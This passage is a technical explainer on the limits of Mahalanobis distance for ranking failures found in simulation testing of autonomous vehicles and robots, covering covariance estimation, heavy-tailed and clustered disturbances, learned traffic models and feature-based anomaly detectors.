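With six components, the squared Mahalanobis distance computed from a sample covariance averages 4.5 times its true value for 10 observations, 1.6 times for 20 and 1.08 times for 100. With 600 components, it still averages about twice the true value when the covariance is estimated from 1,200 recorded trajectories.

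An inflation common to all disturbances would not change their ranking, but the estimated distances also vary around their average. With six components, the standard deviation of an estimated squared distance is about 45% of its average for 20 observations and 15% for 100. The errors are largely independent for failures that depend on different components, so such failures can easily swap ranks from one batch of recordings to the next if their true distances are similar.

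Successive steps of one recording also contain less information than the same number of independent observations. If disturbances have a step-to-step correlation of 0.9, then 1,000 consecutive steps provide as much information as about 53 independent observations for estimating the mean, and about 105 for estimating the variance.

A tester can reduce the amount of data needed by assuming some structure. For example, a six-by-six covariance matrix for one step and a step-to-step correlation for each component require estimating 27 numbers, whereas an unrestricted trajectory matrix requires 180,300, too many to estimate reliably from recordings. The assumption may be wrong, but the tester can use recordings to check whether it is roughly right.

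Outliers cause errors in the opposite direction. Suppose 99 recorded accelerations average zero with a variance of 0.01, and a tracking glitch adds one reading of 3 m/s². The sample variance rises to 0.1, so the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.32. A genuine acceleration of 0.3 m/s², which should have $M=3$, now has $M=0.85$, and every failure that depends on this component moves up the ranking. The larger standard deviation also makes the glitch itself look less extreme, at 9.4 standard deviations from the mean instead of 30.

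### What the repairs do to the distances

Statisticians have several remedies for a covariance matrix that is singular, nearly singular or distorted by outliers. These remedies were mostly designed to keep a calculation stable, and each moves some failures closer to the mean relative to others. The pair of camera errors with correlation 0.9 illustrates the size of this effect.

| Matrix | $M$ of (2, 2) | $M$ of (2, −2) |
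|---|---|---|
| As given, correlation 0.9 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Shrunk 20% of the way to a diagonal matrix | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| With a ridge term of 0.1 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Diagonal | 2.8 | 2.8 |

*Shrinkage* replaces the sample covariance matrix with a weighted average of that matrix and a simpler one. In the table, the simpler matrix is the diagonal of the original, so the variances stay the same and the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.72. This is often an improvement when the sample is small, because strong correlations can then appear by chance. The lower correlation reduces the Mahalanobis distance of combinations that the recordings seemed to rule out. Shrinking towards a matrix with equal variances also pulls the variances towards each other, which reduces the difference between swerving and slowing.

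A *ridge term* adds a small constant to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, so no direction can have a variance below that constant. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) adds 0.01 and uses the squared distance to decide when a simulated robot is in an unfamiliar situation and should switch from a fast neural network to a slower planner. In one version, the robot switches when the distance exceeds the median for held-out data. The ridge changes the distances and this threshold together, which limits its effect on when the robot switches. A tester who converts distances into likelihood ratios has no threshold that shifts to offset the ridge's effect.

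The ridge reduces the distance most in the directions with the smallest variances. Adding 0.01 to a variance of 1 lowers the squared distance in that direction by 1%, while adding 0.01 to a variance of 0.01 halves the squared distance. In the crosswalk example, with the toolbox variances, a ridge of 0.01 would reduce the distance of a 0.5 m/s² acceleration from 5.0 to 3.5 in the direction with the smaller variance, and from 1.58 to 1.51 in the other.

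Adding a ridge to the covariance matrix also makes the distance depend on units. If the tester records accelerations in centimetres per second squared instead of metres per second squared, a variance of 0.01 becomes 100, and adding 0.01 to it has almost no effect. Dividing every component by its standard deviation before adding the ridge avoids this.

The *pseudo-inverse* inverts $\Sigma$ only in the directions where the sample varies and gives no weight to deviations in other directions. Suppose the two camera errors were identical in every recording, so that their correlation is exactly 1. The point (2, 2) then has a distance of 2. The point (2, −2) has a distance of 0, because all of its deviation lies in a direction where the sample does not vary, so it is ranked as most normal even though no such error occurred in the recordings.

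With a ridge of 0.01, the same point would have a distance of 28. Without the ridge, a Gaussian with this covariance matrix would give it a density of zero. To choose between these answers, a tester has to find out whether opposite errors are physically impossible or just missing from the recordings. If they are impossible, the simulator should not produce them, and if they are only missing, the tester can't estimate their likelihood from the recordings.

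*Robust estimators* reduce the effect of outliers. The minimum covariance determinant method, for example, computes the mean and covariance from only a subset of the observations. The tester sets the size of the subset, and the method looks for the subset of that size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. In the example with the tracking glitch, it would leave out the reading of 3 m/s² and bring the standard deviation back to about 0.1 m/s², so the acceleration of 0.3 m/s² would again have a distance of about 3.

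This is a problem for safety work if the reading came from a real person who stumbled or broke into a run, because the method has then removed the kind of behaviour the test was meant to cover. The reading's distance becomes 30, and a failure that depends on it drops to the bottom of the list. Keeping the reading makes moderate accelerations look too ordinary, while dropping it makes extreme ones look impossible. No choice of $\Sigma$ fixes both errors, because they come from the Gaussian shape. The practical course is to check the recording to find out what happened.

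### Checking whether the ranking holds

Since $\Sigma$ is uncertain in practice, a tester should rescore the recorded failures with a range of plausible matrices and compare the rankings.

If $\Sigma$ was estimated from data, the tester can generate alternatives by drawing new samples from the recordings with replacement and estimating $\Sigma$ from each. The tester should draw each pedestrian's whole track or a whole journey, because single steps are not independent. If $\Sigma$ was set by hand, the tester can halve and double each standard deviation, try several correlations between sensor errors, and try step-to-step correlations from 0 to 0.95. If $\Sigma$ depends on the state, the tester should also rank the failures with and without the determinant term.

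For each pair of failures, the tester then counts how often one ranks above the other. If the order never changes, the ranking deserves some trust, at least within the Gaussian model. Otherwise, the pair is best reported as a tie. In the comparison above, the momentary sensor error of 3 standard deviations ranks as more likely than the steady error of 1 only if the step-to-step correlation is below about 0.06. A tester could hardly ever know that a real sensor's errors are that close to independent, so this ranking is too unreliable to act on.

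A rougher rule requires no recomputation. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal and each standard deviation could be wrong by a factor of up to $f$ in either direction, a distance can be wrong by at most a factor of $f$. One failure is then certain to remain ranked as more likely than another if its distance is smaller by a factor of more than $f^2$. For hand-set values that could be wrong by a factor of 2, the distances must differ by a factor of more than 4. The three failures in the first table are within a factor of 2 of each other when the numbers are variances and the small one applies to swerving, so under that reading no part of their ranking is secure.

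A solver trained with independent sensor errors is unlikely to try a small constant bias, so it may miss failures caused by one. The tester should therefore repeat the search itself with at least one very different covariance matrix, such as one that models persistent errors.

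## Disturbances that are not Gaussian

A tester can have the right mean and covariance matrix and still rank failures wrongly, because distributions of very different shapes can share both. The Mahalanobis distance $M$ gives the right order only if the density depends on $M$ alone and falls as $M$ grows.

Statisticians call a distribution *elliptical* if its density depends on the disturbance only through $M$:

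$$p(\mathbf{x}) = |\Sigma|^{-1/2}\, g(M^2) .$$

The Gaussian is the case where $g(M^2)$ is proportional to $e^{-M^2/2}$. For any strictly decreasing $g$, sorting single disturbances by increasing $M$ also sorts them by decreasing density.

How much the densities differ does depend on $g$. The Student t distribution is elliptical and has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so large deviations are more common. Its number of degrees of freedom, $\nu$, controls the tails, and smaller values make them heavier. With $d$ components and covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

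$$g(M^2) \propto \left(1+\frac{M^2}{\nu-2}\right)^{-(\nu+d)/2} .$$

For one component and $\nu=3$, this is $(1+M^2)^{-2}$. A failure at a distance of 3 has about 14 times the density of a failure at 6, compared with about 730,000 times under a Gaussian.

### One large deviation or several moderate ones

Ranking whole runs requires more than an elliptical shape. If the steps are independent, the log density of a run is the sum of $\log g(M_t^2)$ over its steps. For this sum to depend only on $\sum M_t^2$, two steps with squared distances $a$ and $b$ must together have the same density as one step at $a+b$ and one at the mean:

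$$\log g(a) + \log g(b) = \log g(a+b) + \log g(0) .$$

A decreasing $g$ can satisfy this for all $a$ and $b$ only if $\log g$ is linear in $M^2$, which makes the distribution Gaussian. With any other elliptical distribution, the sum of squared distances ranks some pairs of runs in the wrong order.

The example below uses two five-step runs with one disturbance component per step. The t distribution has three degrees of freedom and the same variance as the Gaussian, and the log densities omit constants.

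| Run | $\sum M_t^2$ | Gaussian log density | Student t log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 5, four at the mean | 25 | −12.5 | −6.5 |
| Five steps at 2 | 20 | −10 | −16.1 |

Under the Gaussian, the run with five moderate deviations has about 12 times the probability density of the run with one large deviation, but under the t distribution, the run with one large deviation has about 14,000 times the density of the other.

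Heavy tails reverse the order here only because the steps are independent. If the whole run follows a single five-component t distribution, its density again depends on $\sum M_t^2$ alone, and the run with five moderate deviations has about 2.3 times the density of the run with one large deviation. That model suits a driver who is agitated throughout, because a run with one large deviation is likely to have others. Independent heavy tails suit isolated events such as a sensor glitch. A tester therefore needs to know whether extreme values occur alone or together.

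### Heavy tails in recorded driving

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how often vehicles depart sharply from their expected acceleration, using recordings of human and automated driving from the United States, Europe and China. They used a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, then subtracted the predicted mean from the actual acceleration and divided by the predicted standard deviation. The absolute value of the result, $r$, is a one-dimensional Mahalanobis distance calculated with a mean and variance that depend on the traffic.

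Values of $r$ above 5 were on average about 71,000 times as common as under a standard Gaussian. Part of this gap probably comes from the network rather than from the shape of the tails. A factor of 71,000 puts about 4.1% of values beyond 5, but a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 can have at most 4% there. The network must therefore have predicted standard deviations that were too small in some of the datasets.

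The formula that Chen and colleagues fitted gives a cleaner comparison. The probability of exceeding $r$ is

$$P(\text{distance} > r) = \left(1+\frac{r}{a}\right)^{1/k} ,$$

where $a>0$ sets the scale and $k<0$ sets how slowly the tail falls. For acceleration along the road at one German motorway site, $a$ is 2.21 and $k$ is −0.223. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of 1.06, so the network's predictions were about right there. It still puts 0.5% of values beyond 5, or about 8,700 times the Gaussian figure. Laplace and Student t distributions also fitted the datasets better than a Gaussian, but their estimates of the probability beyond 5 were still wrong by roughly a factor of ten.

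Chen and colleagues then ran a traffic simulator with each model. With Gaussian deviations, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas about 70 would be expected at the real rate of about two per million miles. With the fitted power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles. These results support the heavier tail, at least for vehicles, but they do not test how well the model ranks individual failures.

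The distribution of recorded accelerations is not elliptical either. In *Statistical Characteristics of Driver Acceleration Behavior and Its Probability Model*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) analysed 123.6 million readings from 32 drivers in and around Shanghai. The contours of equal density had four sides because drivers rarely brake hard and steer hard at the same time. The contours also extended much further for braking than for speeding up. Of 17 families of distributions, the Pareto fitted best in each direction, with a heavy tail for most of these accelerations.

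The fitted Pareto model can reverse the Mahalanobis ranking of two disturbances, even within a single time step. The root-mean-square values are 0.74 m/s² for braking and 0.36 m/s² for leftward acceleration. Braking at 4.5 m/s² in a straight line therefore has $M=6.1$, while braking at 3 m/s² and accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² has $M=4.9$. Mahalanobis distance ranks the combined disturbance as more likely, but under the Pareto model the straight-line braking has about 19 times the probability density.

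Sensor errors vary with the hardware, and Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, describe real sensor noise as complex, skewed and expensive to characterize. They applied AST to a commercial truck's driving software and modelled errors in the position of a nearby vehicle as Gaussian, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 m plus 2 cm per metre of distance. They treat this model as an upper bound because, they argue, a sensor that meets the requirement will produce errors no larger than the model's.

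But a heavy tail eventually exceeds that of any Gaussian, however wide. Suppose real errors follow the t distribution above with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the tester cautiously uses a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 m. Errors beyond 10 m are then about 730 times more common in reality than in the model. The Gaussian can bound the tail only up to a stated error size, and the tester would need a separate limit on how often the sensor's errors exceed that size.

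### Several clusters

Suppose half of all pedestrians slow down when they notice a car and the other half speed up. Their accelerations cluster around −2 and +2 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.02 m/s².

A pedestrian who keeps a steady pace has zero acceleration and $M=0$, the best possible score. A pedestrian at the centre of either cluster has $M=0.99$. But the density at −2 or +2 is about 2 billion times the density at 0, and only about one pedestrian in 3.5 million has an acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5. An AST solver that minimizes the distance would therefore search for collisions with such rare pedestrians.

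The mean and covariance matrix are correct here, so more data would not help. Mahalanobis distance fails as a measure of likelihood because the density rises before it falls as disturbances move away from the mean.

### Skewed, bounded and discrete inputs

Reaction times are *skewed*, with slow reactions much more common than extremely fast ones. Suppose the logarithm of a driver's reaction time is Gaussian, with a median reaction time of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. The mean reaction time is then 1.08 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.45 seconds. A reaction of 0.18 seconds, too fast for almost anyone, and a dangerous but fairly common one of 1.98 seconds both have $M=2$, even though the density is about 200 times higher at the slow one.

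Gaps between vehicles are skewed too. *Model-based assessment of the impact of driver-assist vehicles using kinetic theory* (2019) derives a distribution with a heavy tail of long gaps and cites motorway measurements that show the same pattern. Long gaps are harmless, but they increase the standard deviation, so even dangerously short gaps can have a small Mahalanobis distance. If gaps average 30 m with a standard deviation of 30 m, a gap of 1 m has a distance of only 0.97.

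Some inputs are bounded. Tyre grip, for example, limits how hard a car can brake. Braking beyond that limit is impossible but still has a finite Mahalanobis distance, so the distance can't be used to rule it out. Within the limits, the distance can rank equally likely values differently. If an input is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, $M$ rises from 0 at the centre to 1.73 at the edges.

A *discrete* input, such as a sensor dropout, has probabilities instead of a density. Suppose a sensor drops out in one step in 1,000, and the tester records a dropout as 1 and normal operation as 0. A dropout then has $M=31.6$ and a Gaussian cost of about 500. The correct cost is the negative logarithm of its probability, $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$. The distance therefore makes every failure that involves a dropout look practically impossible.

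*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) avoids this by giving each discrete disturbance a probability directly. At each step, another vehicle can behave normally, speed up or slow down by a medium or large amount, switch its turn signal, or change whether it will turn. In one failure, a vehicle signals a turn but continues straight ahead, and the car under test pulls out in front of it. The probabilities are assumptions, because there were no driving data to estimate them from.

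### Transforming each input

The first remedy replaces each input with a Gaussian one before computing the distance. In the version that engineers call the Nataf transformation, the tester

1. estimates the cumulative distribution $F_i$ of each input, which gives the share of recorded values at or below any value;
2. converts each value to the Gaussian value with the same percentile, $z_i=\Phi^{-1}(F_i(x_i))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian;
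3. estimates the correlation matrix $R$ of the transformed inputs;
4. computes the squared distance $\mathbf{z}^{\top}R^{-1}\mathbf{z}$.

In the reaction-time example, 0.18 seconds becomes −4.3 and 1.98 seconds becomes 1.7, so the slow reaction now ranks as much more likely. For the heavy-tailed runs, a deviation of 5 becomes 2.9 and a deviation of 2 stays at about 2.0. Half the squared Mahalanobis distance is then 4.3 for the run with one large deviation and 10.5 for the run with five moderate ones, the same order as under the t distribution.

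The new distance ranks disturbances by their density on the transformed scale. To recover the density of the original inputs, the tester has to add a correction for how much the transformation stretches each one:

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{z}^{\top}R^{-1}\mathbf{z} + \sum_i \log\left|\frac{dz_i}{dx_i}\right| + \text{constant} .$$

Step 3 assumes that correlations are enough to describe how the transformed inputs depend on each other. A *copula* models the dependence between inputs separately from their individual distributions, and the Nataf transformation uses a Gaussian copula. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the second is extreme when the first is extreme falls towards zero under a Gaussian copula as the threshold for "extreme" rises, but levels off at 31% under a t copula with three degrees of freedom. If fog disrupts the camera and the laser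 scanner together, a Gaussian copula could badly underestimate how often both fail.

The Rosenblatt transformation does not assume a particular form of dependence between the inputs. It converts the first input as above, then the second using its distribution given the first, then the third given the first two, and so on. The results are independent standard Gaussians. However, the tester needs a conditional distribution for every input, which is unrealistic for a 600-number trajectory unless each step depends only on the recent past. Changing the order of the inputs can also change the distances.

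Neither method works directly for discrete inputs, because a single value such as "dropout" covers a range of percentiles. The tester can instead add the negative log probability of each discrete value to the cost.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

For clustered inputs, a tester can fit a weighted sum of Gaussians:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x};\boldsymbol{\mu}_k,\Sigma_k) .$$

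Each cluster $k$ has its own weight, mean and covariance matrix. The tester chooses the number of clusters, fits the model to recordings and scores each disturbance by $-\log p(\mathbf{x})$. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) uses such a mixture to model naturalistic driving.

The distance to the nearest cluster can be a misleading measure of likelihood because it ignores the clusters' weights and sizes. If only one pedestrian in 100 brakes and both clusters have the same spread, a failure at the centre of the braking cluster has a distance of 0 but only 1/99 of the density at the centre of the other cluster.

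The tester also has to decide how often the model draws a cluster for a pedestrian. If it draws one independently at each step, a pedestrian who alternates between −2 and +2 m/s² every tenth of a second is as likely as one who brakes steadily. Drawing once per run rules out the alternation, but then the mixture has to describe whole trajectories.

Mixtures need more data than a single Gaussian. With six inputs, a five-cluster model has 139 parameters to estimate, compared with 27 for one Gaussian. Beyond the outermost cluster the tails are still Gaussian, so a mixture can describe heavy tails only over a limited range.

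### Learned traffic models

AST does not need a formula for the nominal distribution. Corso and colleagues' definition of the most likely failure allows any density, whether specified by experts or learned from data. A tester with a learned traffic model can therefore replace the step cost with $-\log p(\mathbf{x}_t \mid s_t)$ and leave the rest of the search unchanged.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, show how much the choice of model can matter. They took 2,916 cut-ins from German motorway recordings and described each by the speeds of both vehicles, the sideways speed of the one cutting in and the initial gap. They modelled these data with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns an invertible transformation between the data and a Gaussian, and with a kernel density estimate, which places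 a small bump of probability on each recorded scenario and averages the bumps.

The flow usually fitted held-out scenarios better than the kernel estimate did. For the most extreme scenarios, however, the kernel estimate fitted better with 40% of the data or less, and the two fitted about equally well with more. The same simulated driver had a collision probability roughly 40 times higher under the kernel estimate than under the flow. The true probability was unknown, so de Gelder and colleagues could not tell which model was closer. Learned models that agree on ordinary traffic can therefore give very different failure probabilities.

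Much recent driving research uses learned models to keep simulated traffic realistic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) says that many modern methods start from a learned model of natural driving and modify it to produce dangerous behaviour. In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a model that assigns a probability to each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. At each step, their method takes the 20 most probable combinations and chooses the one that brings the other vehicle closest to the car under test, while avoiding collisions that the car could not prevent.

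Here, the method uses likelihood only to filter the options. The 1st and 20th most probable choices count equally, so it does not rank the failures it finds by likelihood. A tester could rank them by adding up the log probabilities of the chosen movements. Because the choices are discrete, these would be true probabilities, although they would depend on the width of the bins, about 0.16 m/s² for acceleration. The filter also excludes rare but real manoeuvres, which may be the important ones.

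*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reweights a learned traffic model towards trajectories on which the driving software performs badly:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(\mathbf{y}) \propto p_{\text{traffic}}(\mathbf{y})\, e^{-J(\mathbf{y})/\tau} .$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is another vehicle's trajectory, $J$ is the driving software's total reward and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours poor performance. The method updates its traffic generator throughout training, so the generator's probabilities no longer describe ordinary traffic. To rank the failures it finds by likelihood, a tester would have to use the original model's probabilities.

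Some traffic models can generate realistic trajectories without providing a usable density. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes how the WOSAC benchmark deals with this problem. The exact likelihood of many vehicles' joint future is too hard to compute, so WOSAC draws 32 simulated futures, builds histograms of features such as distance to the road edge, and uses them to estimate the likelihood of what really happened. This is a sensible test of general realism, but it is not a way to rank rare failures, because a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000 would be missing from 97% of sets of 32 futures.

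### Checking the shape

The earlier chi-squared check of a Gaussian model is easiest to read as a plot. The tester sorts the $M^2$ values of $n$ recorded disturbances and plots the $i$-th smallest against the chi-squared quantile at $(i-0.5)/n$. For Gaussian data, the points lie close to a line with a slope of 1. Heavy tails bend the right-hand end upwards, while the two clusters of pedestrians would give an almost flat line near 1. Squaring hides the sign of each deviation, so the tester should also check a histogram of each input for skew, and scatter plots of pairs of inputs for clusters and non-elliptical contours.

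These plots give little information about far tails because they contain few points there. The t distribution above puts 0.32% of its probability beyond 5 standard deviations, so 1,000 independent recordings would include about three such values, enough to cast doubt on a Gaussian, but probably none beyond 10.

A model that fits well up to 10 standard deviations can still be wrong further out. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.87 and a weight of 99% can be mixed with another that has a standard deviation of 5 and a weight of 1%. The mixture has an overall standard deviation of 1 and nearly matches the t distribution's probabilities beyond 5 and 10 standard deviations. Beyond 20, the t distribution's probability is more than 80 times the mixture's.

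Larger datasets extend this limit but don't remove it. Liu and colleagues needed about 7.4 million readings, or 205 hours of driving, before their estimate of the joint distribution of accelerations stopped changing noticeably. Their measure of change averages over the whole distribution, so the rarest manoeuvres barely affect it.

Testers can use extreme value theory to check the tail directly. They pick a high threshold and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which values exceed it. *Effects of Predictive Real-Time Traffic Signal Information* (2018) does this for recorded decelerations and finds a heavier tail in one of two groups of drivers. The fit uses the most relevant data, but estimates far beyond the largest recorded value still depend on the assumed distribution.

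Some runs can be ranked without knowing the shape of the tail. The comparison starts by sorting each run's step distances from largest to smallest. If every distance in run A is no larger than the corresponding one in run B, A has at least as high a density as B under any elliptical density that decreases with distance and applies independently at every step. A run with distances 3, 2 and 1 therefore ranks ahead of one with 4, 2 and 2, whether the tails are Gaussian or heavy. The run with one deviation of 5 and the run with five deviations of 2 don't meet this condition in either direction, so a tester can't order them without knowing the tail.

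## Distances from recorded data and neural network features

In the crosswalk example, each step's disturbance is six numbers, and the tester can write down a Gaussian for them. Many driving programs take camera images as input. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, studied a Hyundai network whose input images measure 512 by 336 pixels. A colour image of that size contains 516,096 numbers, and their covariance matrix would have about 133 billion distinct entries, too many to choose by hand or estimate from any realistic number of recordings.

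Testers therefore let a neural network shorten the list first. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect recordings of normal inputs, often the network's own training data.
2. Run each recording $\mathbf{x}$ through the network and save the outputs of one internal layer. These numbers are the *features*, $f(\mathbf{x})$.
3. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the features, either over all recordings or separately for each class of object.
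4. For a new image, scene or robot state, compute the Mahalanobis distance of its features from that mean, or from the nearest class mean.
5. Set a threshold using normal recordings left out of step 3. To flag about 5% of normal inputs, for example, choose the distance that 5% of the held-out recordings exceed.

Calculating the Mahalanobis distance from recorded data requires no simulator and no model of pedestrians or sensors. It also works for any failing input, so people may be tempted to read the distance as a likelihood.

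### An early detector for images

The best-known version dates from 2018. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who tested aircraft systems. They wanted to detect *out-of-distribution* inputs, which come from somewhere other than the training data, because image classifiers often give confident answers to them. Their score is based on the squared distance to the nearest class,

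$$\min_c \; (f(\mathbf{x})-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(\mathbf{x})-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c),$$

where each class $c$ has its own mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ and all classes share one pooled covariance matrix.

They justify the Gaussian assumption by the way a classifier turns features into class probabilities. If every class is Gaussian with the same $\Sigma$, the term $f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f$ is identical for all classes and cancels in comparisons between them. The remaining terms are linear in the features, as in the last layer of a standard classifier (the *softmax*). They conclude that the features might be Gaussian.

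The argument does not work in reverse. Suppose the density of features in class $c$ is

$$p(f \mid c) = h(f)\, e^{\mathbf{w}_c^{\top} f + a_c},$$

where $h$ is any positive function that keeps the total probability finite. Then $h$ cancels too, and the classifier has the same form. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the nearest class mean classified images about as accurately as the original network, but this only tests how the classes differ from each other. The function $h$ controls how quickly density falls away from all of the classes, and a tester would need to know it to say how rare an unusual image is.

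In one experiment, researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and showed it pictures of house numbers. They set each method's threshold to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and counted how many of the house-number pictures each method rejected.

| Score | House numbers rejected |
|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | 32.5% |
| ODIN, an earlier detector | 86.6% |
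| Mahalanobis distance, final features | 54.5% |
| The same, after nudging each image | 92.3% |
| Distances from several layers combined | 91.5% |
| Nudging and several layers | 96.4% |

The detector changes every image very slightly in the direction that brings it closer to its nearest class, then measures the distance. It combines layers by adding up their squared distances, using weights fitted to separate normal from abnormal validation images.

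Most of the improvement over the plain distance comes from these two additions, but both weaken the score's connection to density. The first scores an altered image, and the second sums distances from layers that depend heavily on each other, using weights chosen for detection. The score of the best detector in the table would therefore not be a log density even if the features in every layer were Gaussian.

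### Surprise adequacy

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) brought a similar idea to software testing the same year. It calls an input surprising if the network's internal activity differs from its activity on the training data. One of its two measures of surprise is the negative logarithm of a kernel density estimate of the features. The other is the Euclidean distance to the nearest training example of the same class, divided by that example's distance to the nearest one of another class. Neither measure uses the Mahalanobis distance. The second needs classes, so it does not suit a network that outputs a steering angle.

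They wanted tests to cover a range of surprise, so they divided the scale, up to a chosen maximum, into equal intervals and counted how many contained at least one test input. The maximum excludes inputs so surprising that they may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. A tester ranking failures instead looks for the smallest distance. Retraining on inputs with a broad range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network, by up to 77.5%. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) described it as an open question whether surprise could locate the boundaries at which a network's behaviour changes.

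The Hyundai study introduced the Mahalanobis version. The original density estimate compares each new input with every stored training example, which is slow for large data sets. Kim and colleagues replaced the stored examples with one mean and one covariance matrix per class. Their network assigns each pixel of a road scene to a class such as lane, vehicle or road surface, so they computed a distance for each pixel's features.

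The study was meant to reduce the cost of labelling. At public prices, hand-labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600. If the network tends to be right on unsurprising images, engineers can skip labelling them, and the study reports savings of up to 50% with a negligible loss of accuracy in evaluating the network. The saving depends on distance predicting the network's errors, not on how often such images occur on the road.

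An input can be rare in the data and still have a small distance to its class, because the distance ignores how common and how spread out the class is. The same is true of the distance to the nearest cluster in a mixture of Gaussians. Kim and colleagues, for example, left toll-gate markings out of their analysis because only 32 of the 2,186 test images contained any. Had they kept the class, a typical toll-gate marking would have been close to the class mean and so had a small distance, despite being rare.

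Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, found further problems with the original two measures. They cite an example in which the *AUC* for detecting unusual inputs was 0.99 with one layer and 0.82 with another. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unusual input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In their own experiments on handwritten digits, the measures could also be highly sensitive to randomness in training. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore assign different surprise scores to the same image. How often that image occurs in the world does not depend on the network, so at least one of the scores must be wrong as a measure of rarity.

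### A robot that reads gauges

Several studies from 2026 test the distance on physical systems. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used a walking robot that points a camera at industrial gauges. They trained two networks to predict the next video frame, one on 14 videos of successful readings and one on 14 videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. They counted a video as an anomaly if it was unusual according to both networks. The test anomalies were glare, shadows and blur.

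They compared seven scores, taking the highest score among a video's frames as the score for that video. They set the thresholds by *conformal prediction*, which uses the distribution of scores on separate calibration videos. A 90% threshold, for instance, is the score that 90% of the calibration videos stay below.

The Mahalanobis distance detected all 53 anomalies at every threshold. With the threshold at the highest calibration score, the pixel error in reconstructing frames detected 17% of them, and the other five scores detected none. At the 90% threshold, the error in predicting the next frame's features detected 91% of the anomalies, and Euclidean distance detected 55%.

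Ho and colleagues nevertheless considered prediction error more reliable, because the Mahalanobis distance tended to overfit the calibration videos and could reject a good reading that merely looked different. Applying shrinkage and reducing the number of dimensions made the distance more stable but less able to distinguish normal videos from unusual ones.

This kind of overfitting can arise, for example, when a tester fits a Gaussian to 300 frames with 200 features each. The squared distances average about 199 for those frames but about 612 for new frames from the same source, because the estimated covariance matrix understates the variation in some directions. A threshold based on the original frames would reject almost every new normal frame as well as all the anomalies. Setting the threshold on separate frames avoids the false alarms, though the distances remain noisy.

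The published figures make it hard to tell how serious the problem was. The Mahalanobis distance has an accuracy on ordinary successes and failures of exactly 90% at the 90% threshold and 95% at the 95% threshold. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of the 45 success and 37 failure videos in the test set, so they are weak evidence about new videos. The distance also marked successful readings as foreign to the failure network about 9 seconds before a human observer could classify them, in videos that average 10 seconds, so it probably reflected the general look of the video from the first frames.

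### Robot arms on new tasks

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the Mahalanobis distance as one of 12 baselines for its failure monitor. The monitors were tested on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Their task was to detect, from the models' internal features, runs that would end in failure and to raise an alarm while those runs were still in progress.

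The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successes it does not flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 50%. "New tasks" are tasks that were not in the monitor's training data.

| Model and setting | Mahalanobis, familiar tasks | Mahalanobis, new tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 67.0% | 51.3% | 83.4% |
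| π0, simulated | 78.8% | 63.4% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, simulated | 63.7% | 61.1% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 68.3% | 68.1% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 77.9% | 63.0% | 97.2% |

The distance performed about 15 percentage points worse on new tasks in three of the five settings. A new task changes the features even when the robot performs it well, so a successful run can lie as far from the recordings as a failed one. Park and colleagues also supplied the baseline with examples of failures to match the information available to their own method, so the results do not test distance from normal data alone.

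OpenVLA completed 51% of its simulated runs, so failures were almost as common as successes. Yet a monitor fitted to successful runs is meant to give failed runs large distances. A tester who read those distances as likelihoods would judge about half of the robot's runs improbable.

### A reactor model that can be wrong while looking normal

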